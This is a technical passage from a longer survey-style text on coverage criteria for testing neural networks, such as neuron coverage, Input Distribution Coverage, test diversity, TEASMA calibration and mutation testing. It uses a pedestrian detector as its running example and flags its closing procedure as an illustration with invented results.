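The activation function matters too, as Byun and colleagues pointed out when they compared sigmoid and tanh networks. With the four tests that cover every pair, the example neuron's sum, including the constant, is −2.5 once and −0.5 three times. A ReLU neuron turns −0.5 into 0, a tanh neuron turns it into −0.46 and a sigmoid neuron turns it into 0.38. With a threshold of 0.25, neuron coverage is therefore 0% for ReLU and tanh but 100% for sigmoid, while pairwise coverage is 100% in all three cases.

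One might reply that these are three different networks, so different scores are only to be expected. But networks that give identical answers can also have different scores. The two smooth functions are related by

tanh(z) = 2 × sigmoid(2z) − 1

A developer can replace every tanh neuron with a sigmoid neuron, double its incoming weights and bias, and adjust the next layer to compensate. The new network gives the same output for every input, but its neuron coverage with a threshold of zero can be much higher, because a sigmoid neuron's activation is always positive. The change is simpler in a ReLU network, where doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation without changing the network's output.

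No measurement of the inputs could predict a score that depends on how the developer happened to write the network. This is a serious problem for criteria with a fixed threshold, but not for all white-box coverage. In *k*-multisection coverage, the sections stretch or shift with each neuron's activations, so equivalent networks that differ only in the scale or offset of those activations get the same score.

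### Diversity, neuron coverage and faults in the same tests

Arguments like these rule out a guarantee, but the two kinds of coverage might still usually rise together. Finding out requires an experiment that measures inputs, neurons and faults on the same test suites. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues ran one in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (final version 2023).

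On the input side they measured diversity, meaning how different the images in a suite are from one another. They ran each image through VGG-16, a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, and used the activations of one of its late layers as a list of features. The measure is black-box with respect to the network under test, although, like the learned latent spaces, it relies on the inside of another network. If V is the table of features, with one row per image, then

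geometric diversity = det(V × Vᵀ)

which is the squared volume of the box that the rows span. Take two images with only two features. If their features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the diversity is 1. With (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), which are more alike, it is 0.36, and for two identical images it is 0. Duplicates therefore have to be removed first, and a suite can't contain more images than there are features.

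Geometric diversity is not strictly a coverage criterion, because adding a test can lower it. Two images with features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a diversity of 1, and adding a third with features (0, 0, 0.5) reduces it to 0.25. This doesn't affect the experiment, which only compares suites of the same size, but a tester could not use the score to decide when to stop adding tests.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues first checked that their measures respond to variety in a set of images. They took sets of 100 images of a single class, such as deer, and replaced some with images of trucks, then of other classes, until all ten classes were present. Geometric diversity rose at every step. A simpler measure, based on the standard deviation of each feature, mostly rose but sometimes dipped. A third, based on how well a set of images compresses, did not rise consistently and took about an hour to compute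 for each set of 100, so they dropped it.

They also counted faults instead of wrong answers, which avoids the main weakness of many earlier comparisons. They grouped the images that a network got wrong if they had similar features and the same kind of mistake, and treated each group as one fault. To check the groups, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in a group and tested them on the rest. One network got 67% of the remaining images right, compared with 28% of the images in other groups. The other got 69% of the remaining images right. The groups are clearly not arbitrary, though the 28% suggests that some of them share a cause.

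The main experiment used six pairings of a network with a set of images: digits, clothing, colour photographs and house numbers. For each pairing they drew 60 random suites of each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, which gives 30 settings. In each setting they tested whether suites that ranked higher on a measure also contained more faults. The table gives the number of settings with a statistically significant positive correlation:

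| Measure | Settings out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of features | 10 |
| *k*-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-*k* neuron coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 |

The white-box criteria account for 18 of 210 results. Chance alone would produce about five, so there may be a weak link, but not one a tester could rely on. In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of wrong answers. Diverse test suites apparently found more kinds of error but not a larger number of errors.

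They then compared diversity with white-box coverage in five of the six pairings. Of 175 correlations, 13 were significant and positive, three significant and negative, and 159 not significant. Six of the 16 significant correlations involved *k*-multisection coverage. For suites drawn this way, the variety of the images barely predicts how many neurons or sections they will reach.

This does not prove that variety and white-box coverage are unrelated. With 60 suites, a correlation has to be about 0.25 or stronger to count as significant, so weaker ones would have gone unnoticed. Random suites of the same size from the same pool are also about equally varied, which makes any relationship hard to see. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with repetitive ones and found that coverage usually ranked them correctly. The two results are compatible if white-box coverage can detect large differences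 in variety but not small ones.

The result for faults has a different weakness. VGG-16 supplied the features both for measuring diversity and for grouping the errors, so a suite that is spread out in those features might reach more groups for that reason alone. White-box criteria, which measure the activations of the network under test, had no such advantage. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this problem in two pairings by grouping all the test images, whether classified correctly or not. They found that suites that reached more of these groups did not contain more faults. This is reassuring, but grouping the errors with a different network's features would have been more convincing.

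The study also bears only indirectly on *t*-way coverage, because diversity is based on distances, not on counts of combinations. The tests 000 and 111 are as far apart as two tests of three factors can be, but they cover only half of the pairs of values. Aghababaeyan and colleagues left out the input measure closest to *t*-way coverage, Manifold Combination Coverage, because its published results were no better than those of white-box criteria.

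### Internal features as the things to cover

Single neurons may be the wrong units to count. If testers could find units inside the network that correspond to recognizable features of the input, such as snow or headlights, covering the inputs and covering the inside of the network might become nearly the same task. RACC moves toward this by treating directions in a language model's activations as safety concepts and counting those.

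A more general tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express one layer's activations on each input as a combination of a few features from a long list. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, whereas many of these features respond to something a person can name.

*Less is Enough* (2026) uses such features to measure the coverage of data for language models. It starts from a list of features that matter for a task and defines coverage as the share of them that the data reach. In the common definition, these features take the place of neurons, with *t* = 1 and two states each, reached or not. A tester could also count pairs of features.

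The alternative is to sort inputs into clusters by their whole pattern of activations and count the clusters, much as TensorFuzz does. *Less is Enough* proves that this can misrepresent coverage. If snow and fog fall into the same cluster, a single foggy example makes both appear covered. However, the proof measures error against the feature-based definition of coverage, so it can't show that this definition is the right one. The work is aimed at generating varied training data, and it leaves open whether tests with higher feature coverage expose more faults.

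For the pedestrian detector, features of this kind would have a clear advantage over neurons, because an engineer who learns that no test activates the snow feature knows what to film. The engineer could also compare the features with the image labels. If a photograph labelled "snow" leaves the snow feature inactive, either the feature stands for something else or the detector hasn't registered the snow. Covering every label would still not guarantee that the tests activate every feature, because a feature's activation, like a neuron's, depends on the whole image.

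The list of features also depends on the data that trained the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that an autoencoder recovers a concept less reliably when the concept is absent or extremely rare in the activations used for training. An autoencoder trained without snow, like a VAE trained without it, could give full coverage to a suite with no snowy scenes. The survey adds that one autoencoder may look better designed than another only because its training data was more suitable. Feature coverage scores from two autoencoders are therefore hard to compare, even for the same detector and tests.

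## Which tests are valid and what full coverage means

To calculate a coverage percentage, a tester must decide which tests count and what full coverage would include. White-box and black-box criteria differ on both choices. Most white-box criteria accept any input, and their denominators include every neuron, section or combination, whether or not a realistic input can reach it. Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), a black-box criterion, rejects unrealistic inputs and is designed to count only the combinations that realistic inputs can produce.

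NeuraL Coverage (NLC) has no upper limit, so it can't be expressed as a percentage. Its inventors recommend making it as high as possible, and Kim and colleagues agree that a program could use it this way to guide its search for new tests.

### Unrealistic tests that raise neuron coverage

A conventional program usually checks its input before using it. If a braking program receives a speed of −400 km/h, it reports an error and the value never reaches the rest of the code, so an invalid test covers only the checking and error-handling lines. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) explain in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* that a neural network has no separate code for handling invalid inputs. A picture of static passes through the same neurons as a photograph of a street, and most networks have no way to report that an input is invalid.

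They examined three programs that generate tests to raise neuron coverage: DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. They ran each program on eight networks, four that recognize handwritten digits and four that recognize house numbers. They then used a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same data to estimate how probable each generated image was, and rejected images that fell below a cut-off. They set the cut-off at the value that best separated real digits from pictures of clothing, and real house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs.

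On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid, but the share depended heavily on the method. Over 90% of DeepXplore's tests were invalid when it altered a single rectangle of a handwritten digit, but fewer than 1% were when it added small black patches. DeepConcolic produced no valid tests for any network.

The invalid tests also increased neuron coverage. In a digit network with 52 neurons, the first 100 valid tests from DeepXplore activated 69.2% of the neurons, the first 100 invalid ones activated 67.3%, and the two sets together activated 80.8%. A tester aiming for high neuron coverage would have kept the invalid tests, because they activated six neurons that the valid ones did not. Another 100 valid tests might have activated some of those neurons too, so the example doesn't show how much of the increase required invalid tests.

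Dola and colleagues also compared the valid and invalid tests on four white-box criteria, which gives 96 comparisons across the networks and programs. The invalid tests scored at least as high as the valid ones in 72% of them. But a third of the comparisons involve DeepConcolic, which produced no valid tests. Without it, the share in the published figures falls to 59% (38 of 64). The sets of valid and invalid tests also differed in size, which probably explains why, on *k*-multisection coverage, the invalid tests scored higher on all eight networks for DeepXplore but lower on all eight for DLFuzz. The experiment shows convincingly that invalid tests can raise white-box scores, but its percentages don't reliably show by how much.

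The decision that a test is invalid also comes from a trained model, and such models can disagree. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with a different kind of model, PixelCNN++. The VAE had rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's tests for three of the digit networks and fewer than 1% for the fourth. PixelCNN++ rejected all of them. Both models were very good at telling digits from clothing, but slightly distorted digits are much harder to judge. In their later work on IDC, Dola and colleagues ran three detectors on the same 2,000 generated photographs, and the detectors accepted between 1,628 and 1,845 of them.

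Invalid tests waste time as well as inflating coverage, as Dola (2023) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*. In the 2021 experiment, Dola and colleagues addressed this by adding the VAE's estimate of how probable an image is to the quantity that DeepXplore is designed to increase, and keeping only images above the cut-off. For the digit networks, this produced more than five times as many valid tests from the same starting images. Across both kinds of network, the average time per valid test fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7.

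### The case for extreme inputs

Other researchers want tests to put a network into unusual states. *DeepGauge* introduced boundary coverage, which gives higher scores to tests that do, and *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019) describes the view that a good test set produces activations close to the corner-case regions.

The argument is clearest for robustness. DeepCT, which combines neuron states, searches for failures of a property called local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image *x* if

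every image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *d* gets the same label as *x*

where ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ is the distance between the images and *d* is a limit that the tester chooses, such as the 15% of a pixel's range that Ma and colleagues allowed. An image that breaks the rule reveals a defect even if no camera would ever produce it, because an attacker could produce it on purpose. This approach has its own test of validity, which is closeness to a real image instead of probability under the training data.

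The car maker can't dismiss every improbable image either. Low sun may wash out half a frame, and a pedestrian detector that then reports an empty road with high confidence is dangerous. It should instead warn that the image is too washed out to use, but an ordinary detector can't give such a warning.

Dola and colleagues suggest putting an out-of-distribution detector in front of the network, where it would serve as the input check does in a conventional program. The tester would run the network only on realistic images and the detector on a much wider range. A washed-out frame would then usefully test whether the system flags it. This gives both kinds of test a purpose, but it relies on detectors that can disagree completely, as they did on the DLFuzz images.

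### How IDC counts possible combinations

IDC can estimate which combinations are possible because each coordinate in a VAE's latent space roughly follows a standard normal distribution. The distance of a point from the origin,

√(z₁² + z₂² + … + z*ₖ*²)

follows a known distribution too. Zero is the most likely value for any single coordinate, but many coordinates are seldom all close to zero at once, and seldom all extreme. Most points therefore lie in a shell around the origin, at a distance of about √*k*. In the largest VAE that Dola and colleagues used, with 63 useful dimensions, 99.99% of points should be between about 5.3 and 10.8 from the origin.

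The tester chooses a target density, the share of the distribution to include, which fixes the shell's inner and outer radii. A combination of intervals is possible if the shell contains at least one point whose coordinates fall in those intervals. IDC excludes all other combinations from the coverage denominator.

For example, suppose a latent space has two dimensions and, for simplicity, each is cut at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 instead of into equally likely intervals. This gives six intervals per dimension and 36 cells. With a target density of 95% that leaves out 2.5% at each end, the shell is a ring with inner and outer radii of about 0.23 and 2.72. The cell in which both coordinates exceed 2 begins at a distance of √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 from the origin, so it lies entirely outside the ring. So do the other three corner cells, which leaves 32 possible cells. A test suite that reaches 24 of them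 has a coverage of 75%, compared with 67% if all 36 cells were counted.

A third dimension would make those corners possible again, because the outer radius grows to 3.06 and two coordinates can both exceed 2 as long as the third is small. In general, the shell excludes few combinations when *t* is well below the number of dimensions. In most of Dola and colleagues' experiments it excluded none, though it still helped to decide which tests counted. These experiments used *t* = 3 and 20 equally likely intervals, the outermost of which begins at 1.64. Three coordinates at 1.64 put a point only about 2.85 from the origin, and the outer radius was always at least 5.

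IDC's list can also include combinations that no real image reaches. In one of the VAEs for clothing, one dimension barely varied, and nine of its 20 intervals stayed empty. Dola and colleagues acknowledge that this makes 100% coverage unattainable. The VAE had 15 useful dimensions, so a fifth of the sets of three dimensions include this one, and 45% of the combinations in those sets can't be covered. The highest possible score is therefore about 91%.

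### Neuron combinations that cannot occur

DeepCT has no counterpart to the shell, so its coverage denominator includes every combination of neuron states. Dola and colleagues explain that the activations of a network under test can form any shape, so the tester has no formula for the region that real inputs occupy.

Some combinations are impossible for any input. Consider the first layer of the small network from Sun and colleagues' worked example:

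- a₁ = max(0, 4x + y)
- a₂ = max(0, −2y)
- a₃ = max(0, −x + y)

For a₂ to be active, y must be negative. For a₃ to be active as well, x must be smaller than y, so x is also negative. But then 4x + y is negative and a₁ is inactive. The three neurons can therefore never all be active together, although every pair can. With *t* = 3, dense coverage can't exceed 7/8, or 88%. Sparse coverage stays at 0% however many tests the tester adds, because the only set of three neurons never shows all eight combinations.

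Nobody knows how many combinations are impossible. The 2% to 6% of neuron pairs that DeepCT never fully covered may include some combinations that no image can produce and others that its search failed to find.

Testers of conventional software have the same difficulty with some criteria. For example, one criterion lists every route by which a value can travel from the line that sets a variable to a line that uses it, but tools that build this list from the code include routes that no run of the program can follow. According to Dola and colleagues, testers who don't know the true total have to watch for when new tests stop raising the score. Stopping then may be sensible, but a score that has stopped rising doesn't show that the tests are adequate.

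### When ordinary data already give full coverage

A coverage criterion can also be too easy to satisfy. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, found that two tests could activate every neuron in one digit-recognition network, and that many more errors appeared after neuron coverage reached 100%. Yuan and colleagues describe two neurons for which images of the digit 1 alone give full coverage. Once coverage is full, the criterion has saturated and further tests cannot change the score.

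Ren and colleagues measured how much coverage 5,000 ordinary texts achieved in language models on classification tasks:

| Criterion | LLaMA | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.25 | 96.6% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 60.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% | 70.1% |
| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 10 | 98.9% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
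| *k*-multisection coverage, *k* = 100 | 87.5% | 93.0% | 87.3% |

With a higher threshold or more sections, coverage has more room to increase. But a threshold at which coverage saturates for BERT leaves two fifths of LLaMA's neurons uncovered, so no single setting suits every model.

Sekhon and Fleming proposed a finer criterion to avoid saturation. It takes two neurons from one layer and one from the next, and checks whether each pair among the three shows all four combinations of active and inactive. After 550 generated tests, neuron coverage averaged 98.5% over three digit-recognition networks, while the finer criterion averaged 31%. For ten random digits, they reported 8.9% for the finer criterion and 30.5% for neuron coverage at a threshold of zero. However, 30.5% is exactly the average of the figures Pei and colleagues published for a threshold of 0.75, so this comparison probably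 mixes two thresholds.

On the network that two tests had fully covered, the finer criterion reached only 11.6%. Sekhon and Fleming attribute this to nearly all of the network's neurons being active for nearly every test. If no digit leaves a neuron inactive, no realistic test can cover the combinations that require it to be inactive, so it is doubtful that the missing combinations can occur. A finer criterion avoids saturation by adding more items to cover, but some of them may be impossible.

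Input coverage can also saturate. Dola and colleagues found in preliminary work that IDC with *t* = 2 saturated early, so they chose *t* = 3. Saturation therefore depends on the settings at least as much as on whether the tester measures inputs or neurons.

### Computing cost

Combining neurons also makes coverage more expensive to measure. In Ren and colleagues' analysis, the time and memory for neuron coverage grow in proportion to the number of neurons. For *t*-way neuron coverage, they grow with the number of combinations, which is C(*n*, *t*) × 2*ᵗ* for a layer of *n* neurons. The table compares a layer of 1,000 neurons with a latent space of nine dimensions and 20 intervals:

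| *t* | Neuron combinations | Latent combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 180 |
| 2 | 2 million | 14,400 |
| 3 | 1.3 billion | 672,000 |
| 4 | 663 billion | 20 million |

Ren and colleagues classified *t*-way neuron coverage as exponential, so they left it out of their experiments. This is too harsh on pairs, because for a fixed *t* the number of combinations grows only as a power of the layer's width. By their own formulas, pairs take about twice as much computation as NLC, which they did include. Their memory estimate multiplies the number of combinations by the number of tests, but one bit per combination is enough to record whether any test has reached it. On that basis, a layer of 1,000 neurons needs about 250 kilobytes for pairs, 166 megabytes for sets of three and 83 gigabytes for sets of four.

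IDC's list is shorter because a VAE has far fewer latent dimensions than a layer has neurons. These dimensions are also interchangeable, so IDC needs to check each group of intervals only once, whatever their order. With ten intervals and *t* = 3, this reduces 1,000 checks to 220. Counting the possible combinations took 0.9 to 1.5 seconds in Dola and colleagues' experiments, while checking for out-of-distribution inputs can take hours.

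### What counts as a neuron in a transformer

To measure coverage in a transformer, the tester first has to decide what to count. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately.

Ren and colleagues count four sets of numbers in each block as neurons. The first two are the joined outputs of the attention module's parallel parts, called heads, and the same outputs after a final layer of weights. The other two are the middle and final outputs of the feed-forward network. Ren and colleagues leave out the queries, keys and values, which the attention module uses to work out what each token should take from the others, because they regard these as steps in a calculation rather than separate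 units.

This decision changes the denominator. The version of BERT with 110 million parameters has 12 blocks. Under this definition, each block has 768 + 768 + 3,072 + 768 = 5,376 neurons, for a total of 64,512. Counting the queries, keys and values would add 2,304 per block and raise the total by 43%.

Each neuron also has a separate activation for each token. Ren and colleagues average these activations, much as testers of image networks often average a filter's activations over all positions in an image. Suppose a text has 40 tokens, and a neuron's activation is 8 for one token and 0 for the others. The average is 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.25 the neuron counts as inactive despite its strong response to one token.

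*LeCov* (2024) proposes criteria that treat each step of text generation separately. One counts a neuron as covered if it is active at any step, and another requires it to be active at more than a set number of steps. The first would register the activation of 8, but it makes saturation more likely. A neuron with an independent 5% chance of being active at each step would have an 87% chance of being active at least once in 40 steps. A tester could therefore raise coverage just by asking the model for longer answers.

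### Technical gaps and different aims

Several of these differences are technical. Researchers could agree on which parts of a transformer to count, choose thresholds at which ordinary data don't already reach full coverage, and combine only pairs of neurons to limit the computation. Finding the combinations of neuron states that no input can produce is harder, but researchers could solve part of the problem. In the first layer of a ReLU network, a linear programming solver can determine exactly whether any pixel values put two neurons into the required states. In deeper layers, the answer depends on the states of neurons in earlier layers, and the number of cases to check can grow exponentially.

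Which combinations belong on the list depends on the purpose of the tests, so even a perfect solver would not be enough to choose them. Suppose the solver proves that two neurons in the pedestrian detector can be active together, but only for an image that looks like static. A tester checking how well the tests represent real roads should leave that combination out, but one worried about attacks may want to keep it.

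White-box criteria already reflect both aims, since *k*-multisection coverage increases when tests produce activations within the training range, and boundary coverage increases when they produce activations outside it. More computing power would not settle which aim to choose.

The tester makes a similar choice when setting the target density for IDC. Dola and colleagues suggest a figure such as 95% for a non-critical system and 99.999% for a critical one. The training data can show how rare a scene is, but the car maker has to decide how rare a scene the detector must still handle.

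## What a shared testing framework would need

Testers with different aims could share a framework if they agreed on what its measures must do. Yuan and colleagues drew up eight requirements for white-box criteria when they introduced NeuraL Coverage (NLC), which measures how activations vary within each layer. They wrote the requirements with neurons in mind, but each raises a similar issue for inputs.

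### The eight requirements

| A white-box criterion should | For input coverage |
|---|---|
| 1. describe a neuron's continuous output precisely | applies to distance, but not to weather |
| 2. measure how neurons vary together | count combinations of factors |
| 3. analyse how a layer's outputs are distributed | compare the mix of scenes in the tests with the mix on the road |
| 4. take account of dense and sparse regions | distinguish common scenes from rare ones |
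| 5. be able to use knowledge from the training data | find combinations that the training data lack |
| 6. run as operations on whole tables of numbers | easy |
| 7. update cheaply with each new test | easy |
| 8. need no settings | impossible, because somebody has to choose the factors and levels |

The first four of the eight requirements follow from Yuan and colleagues' view that a layer works as a unit and that its outputs form a continuous distribution. The others are mostly practical. When Yuan and colleagues used existing criteria to guide test generation, calculating coverage took over 80% of the time, and rewriting the calculations as matrix operations made them more than 100 times faster. Two versions of surprise coverage are slow to update because they compare each new test with all the training data. Yuan and colleagues judge that only NLC meets all eight requirements.

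Requirements 2, 5, 6 and 7 carry over easily to inputs. Each new image for the pedestrian detector contains six pairs of levels, so updating the score means marking at most six pairs as covered, however many images the suite already has.

Requirements 3 and 4 are harder to meet. *t*-way coverage counts snow at night once, whether the suite has one such image or a thousand, and however common such scenes are. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects to combinatorial testing for this reason. Suppose a network recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cat images and 100 dog images will give an accuracy of about 94%, and with those numbers reversed, 86%. For the actual mix in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%.

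Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the list of conditions, so that a program can draw tests in realistic proportions. The tester specifies how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each combination. But the two testers could also have reached the right figure by weighting their results. The car maker could use a covering array to make sure it tests rare scenes, then weight the failure rate for each kind of scene by how often that kind occurs. It would need many images of each kind, because a single image can only give a failure rate of 0% or 100%.

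Requirements 1 and 8 conflict with having a finite list of items to cover. Cutting distance at 25 and 50 metres is imprecise, because it treats 26 and 49 metres as the same and 49 and 51 metres as different. Without cuts, though, the tester has no list to complete. Kim and colleagues trace NLC's lack of a maximum to its attempt to meet both requirements. It would be better for a shared framework to drop both requirements and ask testers to publish their settings.

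### Amendments to the requirements

Kim and colleagues find the eight requirements useful, but they put the three basic properties of any coverage criterion first, such as a score that never falls when the tester adds tests. *Computation in an algebra of test selection criteria* describes a general form that gives a criterion these properties. The tester lists subsets of the possible inputs, and a test suite is adequate if it contains a member of every non-empty subset. One subset could be all photographs of snow at night and another all photographs that activate neuron 12, so both can go on the same list. Impossible combinations are empty subsets, so the suite doesn't have to cover them, but the tester still has to identify them.

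Kim and colleagues suggest reporting coverage separately for each layer, much as conventional tools report it for each file or function. Developers could then concentrate on the layers with the most meaningful activations, but they couldn't always rank two test suites. A shared framework would add input coverage as another row in the report.

The more rows a report has, the less likely it is that one test suite will score higher than another on all of them. A report might have six rows, one for input coverage and five for layers. If the rows were independent and had no ties, the chance that one of two similar suites would score higher on all six would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Real rows tend to rise together, so the chance would be higher, but testers would still need to decide beforehand which rows matter most.

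Theory is also unlikely to rank the criteria themselves. One criterion is at least as demanding as another if every test suite that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Kim and colleagues expect that in most pairs of criteria for neural networks, neither will be at least as demanding as the other, as with pairwise coverage and neuron coverage in the example of a neuron with three inputs.

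They therefore recommend comparing criteria by experiment, using real or injected faults. One way is to build a sequence of suites, each containing the previous one, and measure how much each score changes as the suites find more faults. A correlation over such a sequence proves little, so comparing steps of equal size is more useful. If 100 new images that expose five more faults raise the score by three points, and 100 that expose none also raise it by three points, the score does not help find faults.

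### One tool with several scales

Running the measures side by side has become easier. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that calculates neuron coverage and its variants, surprise coverage, Input Distribution Coverage (IDC), coverage of the boundaries between a network's answers, and the share of mutants that a test suite detects. The program stores intermediate results for reuse, such as each neuron's range on the training data, and reports how long each calculation took. It goes some way towards providing the standardized tools that Guo and colleagues list among the field's open needs.

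ADEPT scores each coverage measure separately, so a tester who gets 60% for IDC and 40% for surprise coverage cannot tell which result is more worrying. ADEPT also leaves out coverage of named factors such as weather, and DeepCT, which counts combinations of neuron states.

### Translating scores into fault detection with TEASMA

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a common scale. It uses a test suite's score on a chosen measure to predict how many of the network's faults the suite detects. It learns the relationship between score and faults detected separately for each network, using the training data, which already have labels.

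TEASMA counts faults by the method of *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, which groups similar images that the network gets wrong, but it applies the method to the training images:

fault detection rate = (groups with at least one image in the suite) ÷ (all groups)

TEASMA has three steps:

1. Draw many sets of training images, 300 of each size, and vary the size until the fault detection rates run from near 0% to near 100%. Calculate the rate and the coverage score for every set.
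2. Fit a model that predicts the rate from the score. TEASMA tries a straight line, two kinds of curve and a regression tree, which divides the scores into ranges and predicts one value for each. By default, it keeps the model that fits best.
3. Calculate the score of a new test suite, which doesn't need labels, and use the model to predict its fault detection rate, with a 95% prediction interval.

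The translation is necessary because the same mutation score can correspond to very different fault detection rates. A score of 80% corresponded to a rate of 20% for a network that reads house numbers and 80% for one that recognizes clothing.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues calibrated four measures: the distance and likelihood versions of surprise coverage, which are white-box; IDC, which is black-box; and the mutation score, which measures how well a suite detects mutants. They left out neuron coverage and similar criteria because earlier studies had found no significant correlation between those criteria and faults, so TEASMA provides no evidence on how well they would predict fault detection after calibration.

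The mutants were made by altering the trained network, for example by adding noise to its weights or silencing some of its neurons. On one small network for recognizing digits, an analysis with these mutants took 49 minutes, while one with mutants trained from scratch took over 123 hours.

The correlation between mutation score and fault detection depended heavily on how Abbasishahkoo and colleagues counted detected mutants. Suppose a test suite has four digits, 3, 5, 3 and 7. One mutant gets the first two wrong and another gets all four wrong. The suite detects both mutants, so the ordinary mutation score is 100%. A stricter score counts each mutant once for every digit class, so two mutants and ten classes make 20 pairs. The first mutant fails on two classes and the second on three, so the score is 5/20, or 25%. On the training data, the stricter score had a rank correlation with fault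 detection of at least 0.98, compared with 0.45 to 0.92 for the ordinary one.

They tested the predictions on eight pairings of a network with a set of images, including ImageNet:

| Measure | Lowest R² | Slope | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 0.95 to 1.23 | 9 points |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.67 | 17 points |
| IDC | 0.90 | 1.10 to 1.62 | 18 points |
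| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 0.79 | 1.48 to 8.32 | – |

R² is the share of the variation in the actual rates that a straight line through the predictions accounts for. A slope above 1 means the predictions were too low. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues did not calculate an average error for the likelihood version, whose predictions were far too low for several networks.

After calibration, the best white-box measure and the black-box measure, IDC, were about equally accurate, but IDC always predicted too few faults. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues suggest that this is because IDC does not take the network into account, so images the network gets right can raise the score without revealing a fault, and the training data contain a larger share of such images than the test data. They recommend the mutation score for critical systems and IDC when time is short, since the mutation score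 took about eight times as long.

The size of the test suite may explain much of this accuracy, because the calibration uses sets of very different sizes. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compare the measures with one another, but not with a prediction based only on the number of images. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much any measure contributes.

TEASMA can also count only faults that appear in the training data. When a network gets a test image wrong, the evaluation assigns the image to the nearest existing group. If the car maker's training images contained no snow, TEASMA would treat a failure caused by snow as an existing fault. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues assume that the training and test images come from similar conditions, and they argue that a network whose accuracy drops in new conditions needs retraining anyway. After retraining, the tester has to repeat the calibration.

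TEASMA uses one measure at a time, but a tester could fit a model with two, such as IDC and neuron coverage. If the second measure barely improved the predictions for suites of the same size, the tester could leave it out.

### An illustrative procedure for the pedestrian detector

The following procedure is an illustration assembled from published parts. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the results in it are invented.

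1. *Cover the inputs.* The car maker starts with the 12 tests that cover all 53 pairs of levels, but collects 40 photographs for each test instead of one. People mark the pedestrians in all 480.
2. *Record the activations.* The tester runs the photographs through the detector and stores each layer's activations separately, rescaling them so that neurons with large outputs don't dominate.
3. *Look for tests with mixed activations.* For each test, the tester measures how widely the 40 photographs spread in each layer. NLC is suitable here, because the groups are of equal size and the tester doesn't need a maximum. One test, with a nearby pedestrian in high-visibility clothing on a rainy night, has three times the usual spread. Its photographs form two clusters. In 20 of them, an umbrella hides the pedestrian's head and shoulders.
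4. *Check whether the difference matters.* The detector misses 8 of the 20 partly hidden pedestrians and 1 of the other 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 50. Since the tester searched 12 tests and several layers to find it, the car maker confirms the result on new photographs.
5. *Change the factors.* The engineers add a factor for whether the head and shoulders are visible or hidden. This adds 24 pairs, for a total of 77.
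6. *Calibrate on mutants.* The engineers train copies of the detector with deliberate faults, such as one that never saw a partly hidden pedestrian in training. They then check whether suites based on the new factors detect more of these mutants than suites of the same size based on the old ones.

The new factor doesn't require more tests, because the same 12 combinations can cover all 77 pairs if partly hidden pedestrians appear in the right five of them. Splitting a level can require more tests. If the engineers had divided "night" into lit and unlit streets, they would have added only nine pairs, but they would have needed at least 16 tests to pair each of the four kinds of weather with each of the four times of day.

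The fourth step keeps the list of factors from growing indefinitely. Different kinds of building in the background may also spread the activations, but they don't need a factor if the detector fails equally often with each kind. Wiesbrock likewise uses a "uniformity hypothesis" to decide when to stop refining the description of the inputs. In testing, this usually means assuming that any input from a cell is as good a test as any other.

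This procedure uses neuron activations as a guide to where to look, but does not count them in the score. The engineer's task is also easier than working out what an idle neuron means, because the photographs share the same weather, time, distance and clothing, so the difference must lie in something else.

The final step depends on the quality of the mutants. Ahmed and Makedonski (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, rate mutants by how hard they are to detect and how closely they resemble real faults. For the second rating, they retrain the original network, the mutant and a network with a real fault several times, and record how often each test exposes the mutant and the real fault:

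realism = (sum of the smaller rate for each test) ÷ (sum of the larger rate for each test)

Suppose three photographs expose a mutant in 80%, 20% and 0% of the runs, and a real fault in 60%, 60% and 20%. The smaller of the two rates for each photograph add up to 80 and the larger to 160, so the mutant's realism is 80/160, or 50%. Ahmed and Makedonski used ratings of difficulty and realism to choose which kinds of mutant to generate, and reduced the number of mutants by up to 55.6% while keeping typical levels of both. This saves time, since mutants with faults in their training tend to be more realistic but take much longer to make.

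### Knowing the right answers

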